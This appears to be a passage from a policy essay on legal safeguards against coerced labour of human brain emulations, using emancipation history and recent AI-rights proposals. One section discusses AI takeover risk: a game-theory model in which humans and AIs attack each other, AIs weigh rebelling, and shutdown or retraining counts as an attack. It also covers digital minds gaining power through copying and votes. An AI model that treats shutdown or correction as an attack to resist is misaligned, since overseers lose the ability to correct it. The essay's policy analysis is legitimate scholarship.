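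Nobody can yet be sure which AI systems feel nothing. In a survey of 582 AI researchers cited by The Regulatory Review, the median estimate of the chance that some AI systems would have inner experience within a decade was 25 to 30 percent. Hosts would have a financial reason to deny that any did.

Suppose Nell stops work to demand better pay, and her host can't quickly find another lawyer. If an AI system can do half her job, he loses only half her work and can wait twice as long before giving in. Immigrants gave planters in British Guiana the same advantage in the strike of 1848. But an Indian laborer might run away, refuse to work or go home at the end of his term, and planters had to ship each one across the world. A host could start a thousand more copies of an AI system as soon as he had the hardware.

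Competition from AI could also make coercion less profitable. If it pushed the free wage down from $100 to $30, a host with the costs assumed earlier would no longer gain by guarding an emulation. The emulation would be safer from torture, but she would have less money and fewer employers would want her.

She might do better if she could use the AI system herself. For $4 a year she could hand over the half of her work that it does well and take on twice as many clients. If enough people wanted contracts at a lower price, her income could rise. But if her host controls the only computer she can run on, he can refuse to let her use the AI system, or charge her whatever it adds to her income.

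## Which safeguards the historical record supports

If Nell's host controls the only computer she can run on, her freedom depends on what the law lets her do about it. Most proposals for protecting digital minds are about AI systems in general, and few of their proponents have tested them against what happened after slavery, when planters and legislatures found ways around several of the same protections.

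### Contracts, property and the right to sue

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, mainly to protect people. They consider future systems that are roughly as capable as humans and have goals their owners do not want, and they use a simple game-theory model to show why humans and these systems might fight.

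Humans and AIs can each attack the other or hold back. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. If both sides hold back, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a third of what they would have gotten if both had held back.

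A ban on deleting AIs might help a little. In one version of the game, humans exploit the AIs, but the AIs still obey because they get 1,500 from obeying and only 1,000 from rebelling. But small changes in the payoffs can undo this result, and AIs would have reason to doubt a promise that costs humans money to keep.

Trade works better in the game because both sides gain from it. Each enforceable exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein ignore that people value later gains less, and think that including this would generally just mean more exchanges. That holds only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth 0.06 percent less than the one before, the total never passes 5,000. With one exchange a week, a discount of about 3 percent a year would be enough to keep the total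 from passing 5,000, though the same yearly discount would hardly matter with many exchanges a day.

The game gives hosts little reason to protect someone like Nell, who is alone on her host's computer and cannot attack anybody. Salib and Goldstein accept that humans could dominate weak AIs. They favor giving such systems rights early, mainly to show stronger ones that humans intend to cooperate. They also model humanity as a single player, but a host would keep all the profit from exploiting his workers while everyone shared the risk of a rebellion.

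The rights to make contracts, own property and go to court did little for workers who could not leave. Mississippi's code of 1865 let freed people make contracts, own personal property and go to court. Chinese laborers in Cuba could own property and sue their employers, and Indian laborers in British Guiana had signed contracts.

Salib and Goldstein answer that the rights work only together. If humans could destroy AIs at will, they write, human offers would "resemble threats much more than bargains", so an AI must be able to sue anyone who deliberately harms it. They cite Portuguese inquisitors who singled out wealthy Jewish merchants to extort money from them. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the same three rights and also objects that owned AIs could not choose their employers. By that standard, Mississippi never granted all three rights, because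 it let officials return a worker to an employer by force.

This is a fair answer about Mississippi, but it doesn't fully cover Nell's case. She could sue a host who tortured her, but injury law does not normally require a company to keep serving a customer who hasn't paid. After 1838, Jamaican planters could use eviction instead of violence to coerce workers.

Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs a right to reproduce and any broad right to privacy. Limits on reproduction make sense for a system that could copy itself a million times. But an emulation moves to a new computer by being copied there and deleted from the old one, so a rule that required permission for every copy could stop her from leaving a host. She also needs privacy, because a host who could read her memories might learn the lowest wage she would accept. Salib and Goldstein suggest that denying privacy may not harm AIs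 that don't value it, but a copied human presumably would value it.

### Being able to object

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests minimum standards for digital minds that can feel. Such minds should be able to state their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and express a wish to leave their circumstances. The standards would forbid a host from editing Nell so that she could not complain. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect that developers may train AI systems to prefer servitude. That is harder for the standards to rule out, because a system trained that way could report its preference accurately.

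The words "good reasons" are worrying because Southern labor laws used a similar condition. A Mississippi farmhand could leave for "good cause", but a local justice decided what that meant. Nell would be safer if she could refuse work without giving a reason and lose only the pay for that work.

A worker's wish to leave helps her only if she can tell someone who can act on it. Apprentices in Trelawney stopped complaining because earlier magistrates had let overseers lock them up. The Chinese laborers who testified in Cuba in 1874 spoke to commissioners working for a government that could negotiate with Spain, and the treaty of 1877 released those still under contract.

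MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a right to leave some conditions permanently, which would forbid anyone to reload a copy that had objected to being reloaded. This would make it harder for a host to restart Nell after she refused. But he could load a version saved the night before, which had never objected, so the ban would have to cover earlier versions too. Leaving permanently might also mean being switched off for good if nobody else would run her.

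### Somewhere else to run

A right to move to another host would protect Nell against more of the methods described earlier than any other single rule. If she could leave, her host would lose business by raising her rent, slowing her down or threatening to stop her. This safeguard also has the best-measured evidence. In Caribbean colonies where the plantations collapsed and freed people could farm for themselves, wages rose and imprisonment fell.

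The law would have to make the host hand over an emulation's complete stored state promptly and at cost. Otherwise he could hold it for ransom, as Cuban officials did with workers' certificates. He would also have to delete his saved copies of her, or he would lose little when she left. Deletion is hard to prove, since he could keep a copy on a hidden computer.

The right would be worthless if no other host would take Nell. A government could act as host of last resort, much as Sturge and Harvey wanted the government to sell land to freed people. This need not cost much, because Nell could run at a tenth of her usual speed for 1 a year. She would have a place to live while she looked for clients, although she would get less done each day.

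Such a guarantee could fail in two ways. A government that houses people who have nowhere else to go can also put them to work, as Cuba did in its municipal depots. And if Nell made a million copies of herself, the guarantee would cost a million a year even at the slow speed. The law could limit how many copies of one person qualify, which is better than banning copying altogether.

### Quitting and debt

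An emulation should never face a criminal charge for leaving a job. Planters in British Guiana had workers jailed for missing work, and this rule would prevent a host from doing the same to an emulation. *Bailey v. Alabama* established the same principle for humans in 1911.

Legislatures can get around such a rule by renaming the offense. Alabama treated quitting as fraud, and a future legislature might treat unpaid hosting fees as theft. Justice Hughes's reasoning in Bailey's case suggests a test. If an emulation could make a theft charge disappear by going back to her job, the charge would really be a penalty for quitting.

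A host who could evict Nell the same day might not need the criminal law, so she would also need a notice period. Barbados gave freed workers three months' notice in 1838. If Nell were run at a thousandth of human speed, she would experience three months as about two hours. If the law counted only experienced time, a host could run her at a thousand times human speed and end the notice period in about two hours of ordinary time, before another host had answered her message. The law would have to require a minimum of both ordinary and experienced time.

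Limits on creation debt would keep a new copy from starting life with a loan she could never repay. Ed Rivers's case supports such limits, because the debt he took on to avoid a short term of county labor had grown by the time he changed sureties. A legislature could cap the loan, as LoadBear's terms try to do by requiring a fair chance of repayment, or cancel any balance left after a fixed period.

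Windfall Trust suggests another arrangement, in which AI developers might receive a share of what their creations earn. Nell's lender might similarly take half of whatever she has left after paying for hosting, for at most 20 years. If she earned 12 a year and paid 10 for hosting, he would get 1. If her wage fell to 11, he would get 0.5 and she would not fall behind, whereas an ordinary loan of 30 would trap her in debt at that wage.

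Lenders would then finance fewer copies, because at a wage of 12 this lender would recover only 20 of his 30. Some people who would have been glad to exist would never be made. But lenders would have a strong reason not to create someone who could barely support herself.

The law could also let a new copy cancel terms that her original had agreed to. Salib and Goldstein note that most American states let minors cancel their contracts, because children are likely to make foolish bargains. Nell is an adult, but she had no chance to bargain before she woke up owing money. The right would help her only if she could use it while running on a computer that her creditor did not control.

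These debt rules would not help her much if she could not move to another host, because a host who lost his interest payments could take the same money by raising her rent.

### Inspectors who do not answer to hosts

Every other protection depends on someone finding out what happens inside a private computer. The best evidence that inspection can save lives comes from Alabama, where state prisoners, who had a capable inspector, died less often in the mines than county prisoners. Other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

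The stipendiary magistrates in the British colonies were too few and depended on the planters they were supposed to control. Inspectors of emulations would therefore need secure jobs and a budget that hosts could not cut. A tax on all hosts could pay for them, as long as no host paid its own inspector directly.

A government could solve the shortage of inspectors by making a thousand copies of a good emulated inspector and running them at the workers' speed, which no colonial governor could do with an honest magistrate. But if a host corrupted the original before the government copied it, every copy would favor the host.

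Hosts could also hide workers or show inspectors a contented copy. To detect this, inspectors would need records of how much computing a host had bought and how he had used it. Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs keep such records for regulators so that people can detect dangerous behavior. If hosts had to keep them too, inspectors could use them to discover that a host had paused, copied or deleted a worker without her agreement. The records would be less useful if he owned unregistered hardware, and inspectors who read emulations' memories to check the records would themselves threaten privacy.

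### Protection for close substitutes

Equal protection for edited, simplified and unregistered emulations would stop a host from replacing Nell with a version of herself that had no right to refuse. Free workers can lose a strike when employers can turn to people with fewer rights, as happened in British Guiana in 1848.

A workable rule might cover any mind derived from a scan of a human brain, however much the host had changed it. A host could not then escape the law by deleting an emulation's childhood memories. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that regulation should not wait for agreement about which systems are conscious, and this rule could be adopted without such agreement. It would still leave out AI systems built in other ways, which would be a serious wrong if they suffered, though giving them the same labor rights would be hard to justify if they felt nothing.

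Foreign competition could also undermine the rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that countries without legal protections for digital beings might grow faster than those with them, which could push the latter to lower their standards. Planters in British Guiana similarly cut wages once they had to compete with slave-grown sugar. A country could refuse to buy work done by emulations who were not free to leave, but this could be harder to enforce than a ban on slave-grown sugar. A customs officer could at least ask where a barrel of sugar had come from, while a contract drafted by an emulation might show no trace of where the emulation had been running.

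### Would the Thirteenth Amendment apply?

A legislature that freed emulations by statute could later repeal it, so a constitutional ban on slavery would protect them better. But in 2012 a federal court in California dismissed a suit claiming that the Thirteenth Amendment protected Tilikum and four other orcas held by SeaWorld, holding that the amendment applies only to humans. The court relied on Justice Miller's remark in the Slaughter-House Cases that the word "involuntary" can "only apply to human beings", and reasoned that the amendment's exception for punishment makes sense only for those who can commit crimes.

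Neither reason clearly excludes emulations. Miller was explaining that the amendment concerned the service of persons, not legal burdens on property. He was not deciding whether it covered only humans or also other minds that could talk, because there were none in 1873. An emulation could understand what selling her labor means, refuse to sell it, stand trial and serve a sentence.

Other animal cases support the same conclusion. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) recounts how courts in the United States refused to free two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, on the ground that rights come with duties. Critics replied that infants have rights without duties. An emulation would not need that reply, since she could carry out duties as well as anyone.

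But the ability to commit crimes cannot be enough for the amendment to protect emulations, because prosecutors can charge corporations too. Under the distinction Alexander and colleagues draw, a court would have to class emulations with natural persons rather than corporations. Judges who read the amendment as its drafters understood it in 1865 might well refuse, and they could quote the orca ruling in support.

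State laws against AI personhood would not settle whether the Thirteenth Amendment protects emulations, because states cannot decide what the federal Constitution means. Congress could pass a law protecting them under the amendment's second section, although the Supreme Court might hold that this power does not cover nonhumans. Leaving emulations' freedom to a future court would be unwise when legislators could write it into a statute now.

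If courts ruled that the Thirteenth Amendment protects emulations, its exception for punishment of crime would apply to them too, and prisons might copy inmates to get more forced labor. A statute could prevent this by banning forced prison labor for emulations, or at least by barring prisons from copying them.

### The case for waiting

Chesterman thinks states could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so now, partly because companies could use them to avoid liability. If a driverless car were a legal person, its maker could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. A host could do the same with Nell by having her sign every risky opinion herself. The law could prevent this by making the host liable for work he directed and requiring insurance for the rest of her work, as Chesterman would require financial security for harm done by AI.

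He also calls the comparison between emancipation and recognizing machines "powerful but perilous". It may trivialize what enslaved people won, and no AI system has yet shown evidence that it is conscious. Instead he sets out more limited options, including laws that reserve personhood for humans and their institutions, and a status that lets an AI act for someone else but never in its own name. He would reconsider if a system showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

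These arguments are persuasive about current AI systems but much less so about emulations. An accurate emulation would reproduce the processes in a conscious person's brain, which is far better evidence of consciousness than fluent conversation. If legislators waited for proof, hosts would profit from the delay and could spend the money opposing any change. Chesterman observes that legal personhood is rarely withdrawn once granted, which makes a mistaken grant hard to reverse. But legislatures in the South took back much of the practical value of freed people's legal personhood without revoking it, so legislators can also err by protecting people too little.

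### Could rights give digital minds power over people?

Property rights could let fast, easily copied minds become very rich. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some rights could make it easier for digital minds to take control from people, suddenly or gradually. If every running copy had a vote, the mind that copied itself fastest would win elections.

Salib and Goldstein answer that rights increase the danger only under narrow conditions. An AI would have to be strong enough to threaten humans but still have something to lose by fighting them, and then use its rights to grow so strong that it no longer needed to cooperate. They would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much power the AI gained from a violation rather than on the harm done so far. This is sensible, but a regulator would have to notice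 the violation while the AI was still weak enough to punish.

Their argument about voting is weaker. They take no firm position on whether AIs need political rights, and note that foreign corporations and noncitizens keep their contracts and property without full political rights, because governments that taxed away their property would lose the benefits of trade. Freed people in Mississippi in 1865 are a closer comparison for a worker who cannot easily go elsewhere. They could not vote, and the legislature wrote a labor code for the planters. Emulations without any vote would depend on the goodwill of people who profited from their work. As a compromise, all copies of a person could share a single vote, although copies that had lived apart for years might agree on little.

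Immediate emancipation was orderly in Antigua, but this is weak evidence that giving emulations unlimited rights would be orderly too. No freed person could make a thousand copies of herself or think a thousand times faster than her neighbors, as an emulation might.

The rights that would do most to prevent coerced labor are not the ones most likely to give emulations power over people. Nell can leave a bad host, refuse a task or escape a debt she can't repay without gaining control of anyone else. Letting emulations move carries some risk, because a dangerous one could move to a computer that no inspector knew about. A law might restrict moves to registered hosts, but whoever kept the register could then trap Nell by removing the other hosts from it.
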